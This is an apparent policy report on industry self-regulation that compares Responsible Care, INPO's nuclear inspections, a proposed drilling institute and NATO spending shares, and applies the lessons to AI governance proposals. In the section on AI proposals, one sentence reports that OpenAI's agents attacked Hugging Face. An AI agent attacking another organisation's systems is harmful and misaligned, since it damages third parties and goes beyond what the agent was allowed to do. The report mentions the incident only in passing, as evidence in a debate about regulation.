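The Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested whether members kept their promise to be open about their policies. In 1992 it telephoned 192 members' plants to ask nine questions, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

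### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that companies reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They calculated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than expected counted as dirty for its kind, and a company's score was the average for its plants.

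Members' plants were dirtier than non-members' plants of the same kind, and members also worked in dirtier branches of the industry. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branches. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. In a separate comparison with the years before 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2.

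King and Lenox attribute these results to two kinds of opportunism. A poor performer may join to hide among better companies, or a company may adopt the codes on paper without making the expensive changes they require. Membership then works as insurance, because after an accident the company can point to the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders find it hard to tell members apart.

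They were more cautious about members' slower improvement than later summaries of their work suggest. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test has little statistical power, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

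In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for how members might have differed from non-members from the start. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by an average of 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of that decline.

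To estimate how membership affects a plant's pollution, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use influences on the company's decision to join that should not otherwise affect that pollution. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of their study, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure at a New Jersey plant might make it worthwhile for Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If the New Jersey pressure has no other effect in Louisiana, any resulting change in pollution there comes from membership. But this reasoning fails if Dow's engineers learn ways to cut pollution in New Jersey and use them in Louisiana. For companies with a single plant, the study relies partly on whether they belonged to the association before the programme existed, and long-standing members may differ from other companies in ways that also affect pollution.

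The estimated effect of membership depends heavily on the method. In a simple comparison in the earlier version, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants and 2.6 percent at others between 1990 and 2000. One likely reason for the gap is that dirty plants have more easy improvements left to make, as King and Lenox also found, and members had more dirty plants. After adjusting for such differences, the earlier version found no reduction from membership, and some of its calculations showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent. The studies give good reason to doubt that the programme reduced pollution, but they are weaker evidence that it increased pollution by any particular amount.

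### Fewer serious accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100. Even by the smaller estimate, membership saved $180 million a year.

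The estimated reduction in accidents that involved process safety or breaches of the codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction for all accidents. This is odd because the total presumably includes those accidents, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size.

Membership could well have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and brings inspectors, so the company gains much of the benefit of preventing one, whereas most of the benefit of cutting a plant's routine emissions goes to its neighbours. Even a member acting only in its own interest might therefore prevent accidents if it knew how, and the programme's workshops could teach it without any sanction.

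How carefully a company reports can also affect its emissions figures more easily than its accident count, because the emissions figures are its own estimates. The study counted only accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalisations, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and those are hard to overlook. If members estimated their emissions more thoroughly than other companies, they would look worse on pollution even if they polluted less and had fewer accidents.

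The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly early on, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Compulsory certification

In 2002 the association decided to require outside audits of every member. Debra Phillips, its director of Responsible Care, gave the reasons in the trade magazine *Quality Digest*. By then only 25 percent of the programme went beyond what US regulation required, down from 87 percent in 1988. Improvement had levelled off in some areas, and few people outside the industry recognised or supported the programme. Some members objected that audits would cost too much during a downturn and would replace ethics with paperwork. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry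 Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme.

Certification became compulsory in 2005. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. They could choose a standard written for the programme or one that combined it with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

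According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, auditors read a company's policies and records, observe work at its sites and interview staff. They look for places where the company falls short of the standard or its own rules. They visit the headquarters and a sample of plants. Kuraray's *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council* says that 30 percent of a member's US sites, including its headquarters, must be audited every three years.

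Auditors check whether a company has a working system for setting and pursuing its goals, not whether its emissions are low. A plant with high emissions could pass if it had modest targets and orderly records. An AI company could likewise pass an audit of its procedures while releasing a dangerous model.

Companies apply to commercial auditors for certification, and one auditor, NSF, invites them to transfer certificates they already hold (*RC14001® and RCMS® Certifications*). The companies evidently pay for the audits, since Phillips lists the expense among their objections. An auditor therefore has some reason to avoid being strict, since it could lose the client. A national accreditation board monitors the auditing firms as a safeguard. The auditors are independent of the companies they visit, but the companies' trade association writes the certification procedure and the requirements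 for auditors, as ANAB's *Accreditation for RC14001* shows.

Members report their audit status to the association, and those that fail to complete and pass their audits face its internal governance process. The programme also requires each company's performance data to appear on a public website. People living near a plant can therefore look up the company's figures, but neither rule gives them access to the auditors' findings.

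Two studies tested whether certification reduced emissions or accidents at members' plants. Both compared the change at those plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, which removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

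These results do not rule out a modest benefit. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) say they count all members as certified from 2005, although some had until the end of 2007 to get certified. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any improvement they made before 2005 would be counted in the period without certification. Both problems would make the measured effect too small.

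Vidovic and colleagues also cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 did cut pollution more than others. The ISO 14001 and Responsible Care audits are similar, but ISO 14001 is voluntary, whereas the association required all its members to be certified. Companies that seek an audit may already intend to improve.

### Do weak rules attract free riders?

Responsible Care provides weaker evidence than is usually assumed that a voluntary body without sanctions attracts poor performers that want its label but not its duties. The trade association made the programme a condition of membership, so most members in 1990 had not sought out a new environmental label. They already belonged to the association, which lobbied for them, and stayed when it added the programme.

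Companies that joined later provide a better test. They were somewhat dirtier than companies that stayed out, but King and Lenox found little difference between them and existing members, and no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or clean ones were leaving. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which covers ten years in the industry, also found that companies seemed to take part to maintain an institution that helped the whole industry, rather than to gain a benefit reserved for members.

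A dirty company may also join because it needs help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found signs that companies with more difficulty cutting pollution were more likely to join, and suggest that they wanted to learn from others. This could make a useful programme look useless. Suppose that some plants can cut pollution by 8 percent a year on their own and others by only 2 percent, and that the programme adds 1 percentage point for every member. If a fifth of members' plants and half of non-members' plants are the faster kind, members cut pollution by an average of 4.2 percent a year and non-members by 5 percent.

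The claim that members shirked after joining has better support, because the 2013 pollution study found no benefit even after adjusting for such differences. It is harder to show that they shirked because there were no sanctions, since no chemical association ran the same programme with real penalties for comparison. King and Lenox point to the nuclear industry's institute, which was backed by a government regulator, but that industry also had fewer companies and less competition. Certification added outside checks of procedures but no clear penalty for high emissions, so its disappointing results are weak evidence of what expulsion or fines would have achieved.

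Whether a member was free-riding also depends on which shared good it was supposed to provide. The members set up the programme to protect their reputation, and Barnett and King's results suggest that it did, even though members apparently did not pollute less as a result. A member that paid its dues, attended the meetings and avoided spectacular accidents may have given the other members all they wanted from it. The people living near its plants had reason to feel cheated, but as non-members they had no vote on the rules.

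Researchers could find this out only because the government had collected emissions data from both members and non-members since before the programme existed. King and Lenox warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A consortium that wants to know whether membership changes anything would need comparable records from before each company joined, and from some companies that never joined.

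## Peer inspection of nuclear plants by the industry's own institute

US nuclear operators went further than the chemical companies. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after an accident that harmed all of them, and they pay it to inspect and rate every plant. INPO shows each plant's rating to the chief executives of all the other operators.

### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, lists 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence among the consequences of the accident, though high building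 costs also deterred companies.

Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from a phrase used in the industry, and based his account of the industry's reform on well over a hundred interviews. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an island. Since 1975 the law had required every operator to help pay the costs after a major accident at another's plant. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, this shared liability did not lead operators to police each other.

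A careful operator has reason to pay for inspections of other operators' plants, because an accident at any one of them could cripple the whole industry. Suppose that 65 sites each have a 0.01 percent chance per year of such an accident, and another, badly run site has a 2 percent chance. The badly run site accounts for about three-quarters of the total risk, so the other operators can do far more for the industry by improving that site than by perfecting their own.

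The utilities also had less to lose by helping one another. In 1979, most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a better-run plant in one state took no customers from a plant in another.

But a shared reputation can also give companies a reason to keep problems quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

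### How an inspection works

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes the inspections in detail. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest join for that one inspection and must come from utilities other than the one being inspected.

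An inspection takes five to six weeks. The team first spends two weeks studying data from the plant, then two weeks on site. Inspectors watch how people operate and maintain the plant, test operators in a simulator and, where possible, observe a start-up or shutdown. They also look at training, radiation exposure and how managers respond to mistakes. After the visit the team takes a week to review its findings and write the report, and may take another week to go through it with INPO's president. INPO does not write its reports as checklists, because it does not want managers to aim at completing a list.

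The plant gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5 and has to state what it will do about each problem. INPO follows up at weak plants and arranges help from other operators. The report stays confidential, but if a finding would be useful elsewhere, INPO posts it on a private website without naming the plant.

Once a year, however, INPO's president meets privately with the operators' chief executives and shows them every site's rating. Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* describes this as a forced ranking from best to worst. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1 and does not mention the rest. In 2011, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4.

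Members' contributions are easy to compare, since each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to about $950,000 per reactor and was 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. The utilities also lend staff. With 33 inspections a year and about seven single-visit members on each team, they release some 230 people a year for at least two weeks each. Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, reports that about 60 more were on longer loans in January 2026, alongside INPO's own staff of 300. Utilities benefit from these loans because their people return having seen how others run their plants.

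### Peers, premiums and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies first on embarrassment. The company pays for repairs, but the chief executive personally has to account for a bad plant in front of 25 peers. Those peers may also offer to lend the company staff, which makes it easier to admit a problem.

Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor ratings. Most operators cover damage to their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL's staff visit INPO at least once a year to read the ratings, though they may not take copies, and NEIL charges highly rated sites less. Because premiums can rise in small steps, a poor rating can cost a company money without anyone having to expel it.

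An operator that left INPO would have to show its insurer, NEIL, that it had arranged equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss withdrawing its insurance. No operator had left by 2011. The risk of losing insurance gives INPO a threat of exclusion that the Frontier Model Forum lacks, because an AI company that left the Forum would lose access to warnings but could still sell its models.

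The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them down, backs up both. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an argument that the industry polices itself only as long as it expects stricter federal rules if it stops.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of these sanctions in the 1980s. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

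| Date | Warning or event | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and tells the chief executive | Starts an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | INPO rates the plant 5 | Managers react defensively |
| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company and writes to its chief executive | Draws up a broader plan |
| October 1986 | INPO rates the plant 4 | Reorganises and hires six outside engineers to improve operators' conduct |
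| March 1987 | The NRC learns that operators have been sleeping on duty and orders a shutdown | Blames mainly the plant's staff |
| September 1987 | INPO rates the plant 5 again | Says it has just reorganised |
| January 1988 | INPO writes to the board | Its president resigns in February |

INPO's 1985 inspection had already recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs, according to the *peach bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. Pate warned the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The commission's report describes a 5 as a rating that triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for another 15 months.

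Accounts differ on why the plant was finally shut down. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. According to Pate's letter, the six engineers alerted the NRC after complaining to the company's managers without success. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) confirms that the agency received a report of sleeping operators on 24 March and ordered the shutdown a week later. Pate's chronology mentions no INPO inspector finding anyone asleep before then. Operators would presumably stay awake for an inspection, but the engineers were on shift with them for months.

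Even after the shutdown, the company at first refused to show INPO the interviews from an internal investigation. Its chief operating officer agreed only after a long telephone call with Pate. According to the interviews, everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights. The company's reports to INPO had made the situation sound less serious.

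The audience changed in 1988, when Pate told the board that the senior managers were responsible and that moving the same people to new positions would solve little. He also asked the company to send copies of his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. When Austin forwarded the letter, he commented that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

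The insurer alone had not been enough. The company had arranged in 1984 for NEIL to receive each of INPO's evaluation reports, so NEIL should have known about the first five long before the shutdown. The NRC's $200,000 fine in June 1986 had not changed much either. The shutdown was far more expensive. Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put its cost at about $250 million by April 1989, when the NRC voted to let the plant restart. That figure includes the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, a record at the time. Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators.

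The Peach Bottom case gave INPO a reputation for being able to remove executives who ignored it, but INPO's confidential warnings had already failed for three years. An inspection body that promises confidentiality needs to decide in advance when it will bypass a chief executive and whom it will tell.

### Did the inspections make plants safer?

US plants became much more reliable after 1979. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates compared with the 1980s. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, credits INPO with today's high levels of safety and calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full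 output.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. From the late 1990s, several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave plant owners a new reason to keep their reactors running. Every operator also joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry.

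The ratings might help, but they are secret. Even with them, a researcher could not just check whether plants improved after a bad rating, because a plant will usually do better after its worst year anyway. A fairer test would compare plants that narrowly got a 3 with plants that narrowly got a 2. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how operators came to put pressure on each other, but they cannot show how many accidents this prevented.

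The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

INPO probably saved operators money, whatever its effect on public safety. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At the 2010 fee, avoiding one such shutdown per reactor every ten years would roughly cover an operator's payments. Operators therefore benefit privately from the fee as well as supporting the industry's reputation, which makes membership easier to sustain than a promise of restraint.

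### Newcomers and the world association

New reactor companies have not had this experience, and many doubt that they need INPO. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit but that the company would keep using INPO's best practices. Aalo thus benefits from guidance that members paid for, much as xAI benefits from the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. However, INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, and a company with no plant in operation has little for INPO to inspect. In July, TerraPower became a full member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

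The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections of power plants. Nieh justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But some of INPO's influence comes from operators' fear of the NRC, so a weaker regulator could also weaken the private inspections that are supposed to make up for it.

Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and it extends peer review to other countries. Every company in the world with a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it, according to INPO's *our Partners*. INPO runs the association's Atlanta centre, one of several regional offices. Gallier lists Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that INPO and the Atlanta centre cover.

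The world association's wider membership makes sense because an accident in one country can harm the nuclear industry in others. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan set back plans for new reactors in the United States and helped turn Germany against nuclear power. The plant's operator was a member of the association. But the association has no single insurer or regulator to turn to when a member ignores its advice. If a case like Peach Bottom arose in a country whose government wanted the plant to keep running, foreign executives could do little more than complain.

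### An institute for offshore drilling

The Deepwater Horizon blowout in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission argued that the oil industry should set up its own safety institute, modeled on INPO, to work alongside government inspectors. One company's accident had again hurt all the others, and the industry could easily afford the cost. The government could also compel companies to join, because it owns the oil under federal waters and can set conditions on drilling leases.

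Most of the commission's requirements concerned independence and force:

- The institute had to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group.
- Chief executives and boards had to back rigorous audits by the institute's staff and experts on loan from members.
- Companies should report their audit scores to their boards and insurers.
- The institute should inspect the riskiest operations first, since it could not cover all of them at once.

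The commission wanted to keep the lobbying group out because it already wrote technical standards for drilling, and one industry representative said these had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could meet. A body that needs its members' consent for each standard can rarely set one stricter than its least willing member will accept. The government had then copied many of these standards into federal rules.

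The commission saw several obstacles. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drilling companies move between sites and keep changing their technology. An inspector on loan from a rival might see something worth copying, and Michael Bromwich, the government's chief offshore regulator, warned that companies could resist inspections for this reason. Companies also feared that cooperating on safety would expose them to antitrust claims. The commission did not think the industry's fragmentation ruled out the proposal, noting that nuclear operators had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island. *The spill report*, in Oil & Gas Journal, said the proposal deserved serious attention.

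The oil industry also has a record of letting shared efforts decline. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, oil companies promised substantial money for research into cleaning up spills, but those commitments faded with memories of the accident. In 2010 four large companies pledged $1 billion for equipment to contain a blown-out well, which non-members could use under paid contracts. Charging for access stops outsiders from using the equipment for free but doesn't ensure that members keep paying to improve it, and the commission feared that this venture too would become underfunded.

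### Proposals for AI

The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* found that writers on domestic safety rules were quite optimistic about adapting nuclear methods to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, proposes a compulsory mutual insurer for AI companies, modeled on INPO and NEIL. The mutual would cover catastrophes, inspect its members and set their premiums. Companies could not avoid it by setting up their own insurers, and government approval would protect the safety work from antitrust claims.

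Trout argues that this would help even if no company wanted to free-ride. Well-meaning developers can misjudge a danger, and the more developers there are, the more likely one of them is to release something harmful. Suppose each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous model to be safe, and their errors are independent. The chance of a release is 41 percent if any one of them can release it, but under 1 percent if three of the five must agree. Companies that used similar tests would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Trout suggests that votes for the mutual's board would be the closest practical way to give companies a say over each other's conduct.

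Trout calls the Frontier Model Forum a possible "germ" of such a body but says it is still very far from resembling INPO. He also expects trust between competitors to be a serious problem. He works for a company that insures AI, which gives him an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research.

An insurer's threat is only as large as the loss it covers. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Insurers also have few accidents to base premiums on. Trout replies that they would at least pay attention to rare disasters that optimistic founders tend to neglect.

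Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, prefers the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which every US brokerage firm must join. He points out that INPO has no formal government supervisor and that nuclear operators created it only after regulation and insurance had failed to prevent Three Mile Island. In his plan, Congress would require frontier developers to join the Frontier Model Forum and create a new agency to supervise it. The Forum would write binding rules and could fine a company or suspend a model. The financial authority has more than 3,000 members, while an AI version might have a dozen, each with great political influence, so Thomas would add independent directors to the board and strong protection for whistleblowers.

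Campaigners object to relying on voluntary industry bodies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, dozens of technology companies announced a voluntary AI safety alliance. Public Citizen responded in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that the attack should end the "illusion" that such initiatives can replace government rules. INPO's history partly supports this objection, since its warnings about Peach Bottom had little effect until the NRC closed the plant.

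Some of INPO's methods would also need to change for AI. Removing a plant's name from a report hides it among 66 sites, but six AI companies could probably guess which of them a report described. Inspections every two years suit a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company may release several models in that time. A reactor operator visiting another plant in 1980 could not have used what he learned to take its customers, whereas an engineer on loan from a rival AI company could learn how its competitor trains its models and help the rival win customers. An AI inspectorate would therefore need more permanent staff than INPO has and fewer inspectors on loan from rivals.

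## Disputes over shares of defence spending in NATO

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, publishes what every member spends on defence, whereas INPO keeps its ratings confidential. NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so each gains from what the others spend. The members have argued about free-riding for more than 60 years, often in public.

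### Why large allies paid more

American commentators complained in the 1960s that the United States carried too much of NATO's defence burden. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked whether national self-interest could explain the unequal shares, without assuming that some allies were more virtuous than others.

In their model, each country chooses between more defence and the other things it could buy. Its allies' forces protect it too, which has the same effect as extra income, and it spends part of that gain on other things. Suppose a large country would buy 10 units of defence on its own and a small one would buy 4. Once they are allies, the small country gets the large one's 10 units for free, so it buys none, and the large one still buys 10.

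The result that the small country contributes nothing assumes that a country's demand for defence doesn't depend on how much money it has left. Without this assumption the small country contributes something, but still less than its proportional share, because an extra unit of defence costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to a country with twice the people and income. The exception is all-out war, when a country may want all the defence it can get. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew.

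Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on 14 allies in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0 percent, Denmark 3.3 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. The rank correlation between the size of an ally's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This was statistically significant, but with so few countries, a single one can change the result substantially. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73.

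Portugal's war was a private benefit, meaning that its forces were serving Portugal alone. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later work that includes such benefits in what economists call the joint product model. When countries gain more privately from their forces, they have less reason to leave defence to others, and the tendency for large allies to overpay is weaker. Olson and Zeckhauser had already concluded from such benefits that allies may contribute more when they distrust each other.

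In 2026 the largest economies in NATO no longer spend the highest shares of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis of NATO's July figures by an Estonian research institute, puts Lithuania at 5.33 percent, Estonia at 5.11 and Latvia at 4.92. The United States spends 3.17 percent, Germany 2.69 and France 2.22, according to iDNES.cz's *Česko letos splní dvouprocentní cíl výdajů na obranu, ukazují odhady NATO* (2026). The Baltic states are small, but they border Russia and would probably be among the first countries it attacked.

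### Sharing the cost of each extra unit

Olson and Zeckhauser found the opposite pattern in NATO's spending on shared pipelines and supply depots. The allies split these costs by negotiated percentages, and the smaller countries tended to pay more relative to their incomes (a correlation of −0.54).

The four-member game shows why cost-sharing helps. A member that contributes a unit alone pays 1 and gets back 0.4, so it keeps the unit. If the members instead vote on each unit and split the cost equally, each pays 0.25 and gets back 0.4, so all four vote for it. A member that got back only 0.2 would vote against it, so members that benefit less need to pay a smaller percentage of the cost.

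The pipelines are an imperfect test, because most were in the smaller European countries, which earned money from building them and eventually owned them. But Olson and Zeckhauser thought this kind of arrangement was more promising than moral pressure. They warned that American appeals for "fair" shares were likely to be divisive, since small countries were only following their interests, as large ones were.

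### From 2 percent to 5 percent

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the allies' leaders met in Wales and promised to "aim to move towards" 2 percent within a decade. This was weaker than the binding commitments the United States reportedly wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Wales Summit*. In 2023 the leaders made 2 percent a minimum.

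NATO members committed at The Hague in June 2025 to raise defence-related spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent of GDP must go to core defence, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Spain negotiated an exemption and has ruled out spending more than 2.1 percent, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

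In the table below, the figures up to 2024 come from a June 2024 NATO report, in which those for 2023 and 2024 are estimates. The later counts come from ICDS.

| Year | Allies at 2 percent or more | Real change in spending by Europe and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | −0.9% |
| 2017 | 4 | +5.9% |
| 2020 | 9 | +4.7% |
| 2021 | 6 | +2.5% |
| 2022 | 7 | +3.7% |
| 2023 | 10 | +9.3% |
| 2024 | 23 | +17.9% |
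| 2025 | 28 | nearly +20% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 30 | roughly +10% |

Three of 27 allies met the 2 percent guideline in 2014, and NATO expects 30 of 31 to meet it in 2026. Slovenia is the exception, at 1.61 percent. These counts exclude Iceland, which has no armed forces. The three Baltic states, Poland and Greece are already above 3.5 percent. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) adds that 17 allies should meet the separate 1.5 percent guideline in 2026.

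### Definitions, reports and Czech roads

Each country's defence ministry reports the country's spending to NATO under an agreed definition. The definition covers what a national government pays for its own armed forces, those of other allies or the alliance's common needs (NATO, 2026). This includes soldiers' pensions and research that does not lead to a weapon. Civil defence is excluded, and spending on police or coast guards counts only in proportion to the forces that are trained and equipped as soldiers and could realistically deploy abroad.

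Since 2014 the allies have reviewed their progress every year. The Hague agreement added a general review in 2029 and annual plans in which each country must show a credible path to 3.5 percent.

Allies' reports of their own spending need checking. In March 2026, NATO's annual report said that every ally had reported spending at least 2 percent of GDP in 2025. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) says that NATO then reportedly asked the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Albania to resubmit some of their data. By July NATO had put their spending at 1.86, 1.57 and 1.48 percent. Creative accounting may not explain all of the difference, because the revision also replaced planned spending with actual spending.

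The Czech case does involve relabelling. The government planned to spend about 185 billion koruna on defence in 2026, or 2.07 percent of GDP. Lidovky.cz's *Výdaje na obranu budou prioritou, vzkázal šéf NATO. Česku hrozí propad* (2026) reports that 30 billion of this sat outside the defence ministry's budget, mainly in transport projects, and that experts doubted NATO would count it as defence spending. Without it, the share was about 1.73 percent. Deputy prime minister Karel Havlíček replied that the transport spending was closely connected with defence. In April, Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said NATO recognised only 1.78 percent for the year, according to News' *Czech premier says NATO data shows country will miss its 2% defense* (2026).

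In July, NATO's estimate for the Czech Republic rose to just above 2 percent. Nieuws.nl's *NAVO-uitgaven 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to heavy pressure before the Ankara summit that month. But according to NV's *Словенія може стати єдиною країною НАТО, яка не виконає зобов’язання* (2026), NATO's report did not explain how the country reached that level. In September Babiš was still promising to reach 2 percent the following year, which suggests he didn't expect to reach it in 2026.

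Spending on a road that NATO rejects as core defence may still count towards the looser 1.5 percent target. Al-Monitor's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada's defence spending* (2026) lists adapting roads and bridges for heavy military vehicles among that target's purposes. The target lets governments report such projects honestly, but it also makes the headline figure of 5 percent easier to reach without adding soldiers or weapons.

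### What a percentage of GDP leaves out

Under a spending target, a country that overpays for its tanks scores better than one that buys the same tanks for less. Spending is also a poor measure of readiness, such as how many units could move within a week.

Suppose two allies each spend $10 billion on defence. The first divides it as the average ally did in 2014, with almost 60 percent going to personnel and 13 percent, or $1.3 billion, to equipment. The second follows the 2025 average, with 35 percent going to personnel and nearly 32 percent, or about $3.2 billion, to equipment. Both count as spending the same amount. NATO's separate guideline that at least 20 percent should go to equipment distinguishes them, but it still measures money.

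The percentage can also rise without any increase in spending. If spending stays the same and GDP falls by 5 percent, a share of 1.95 percent becomes 2.05. Something like this probably happened in 2020, when the pandemic shrank economies and nine allies met the guideline. In 2021 only six did, although European and Canadian spending had gone up again.

Some contributions hardly appear in the spending figures. A country that hosts foreign bases gives up land and may become a target, and a country that sends troops to a dangerous joint mission may lose more of them than its partners do.

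NATO's figures also include spending that may do little for the alliance. The United States produces 52 percent of the allies' combined GDP and accounts for 60 percent of their defence spending, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. But many American forces are in Asia and the Middle East, and the figures include all spending on them, as they did for Portugal's forces in Angola.

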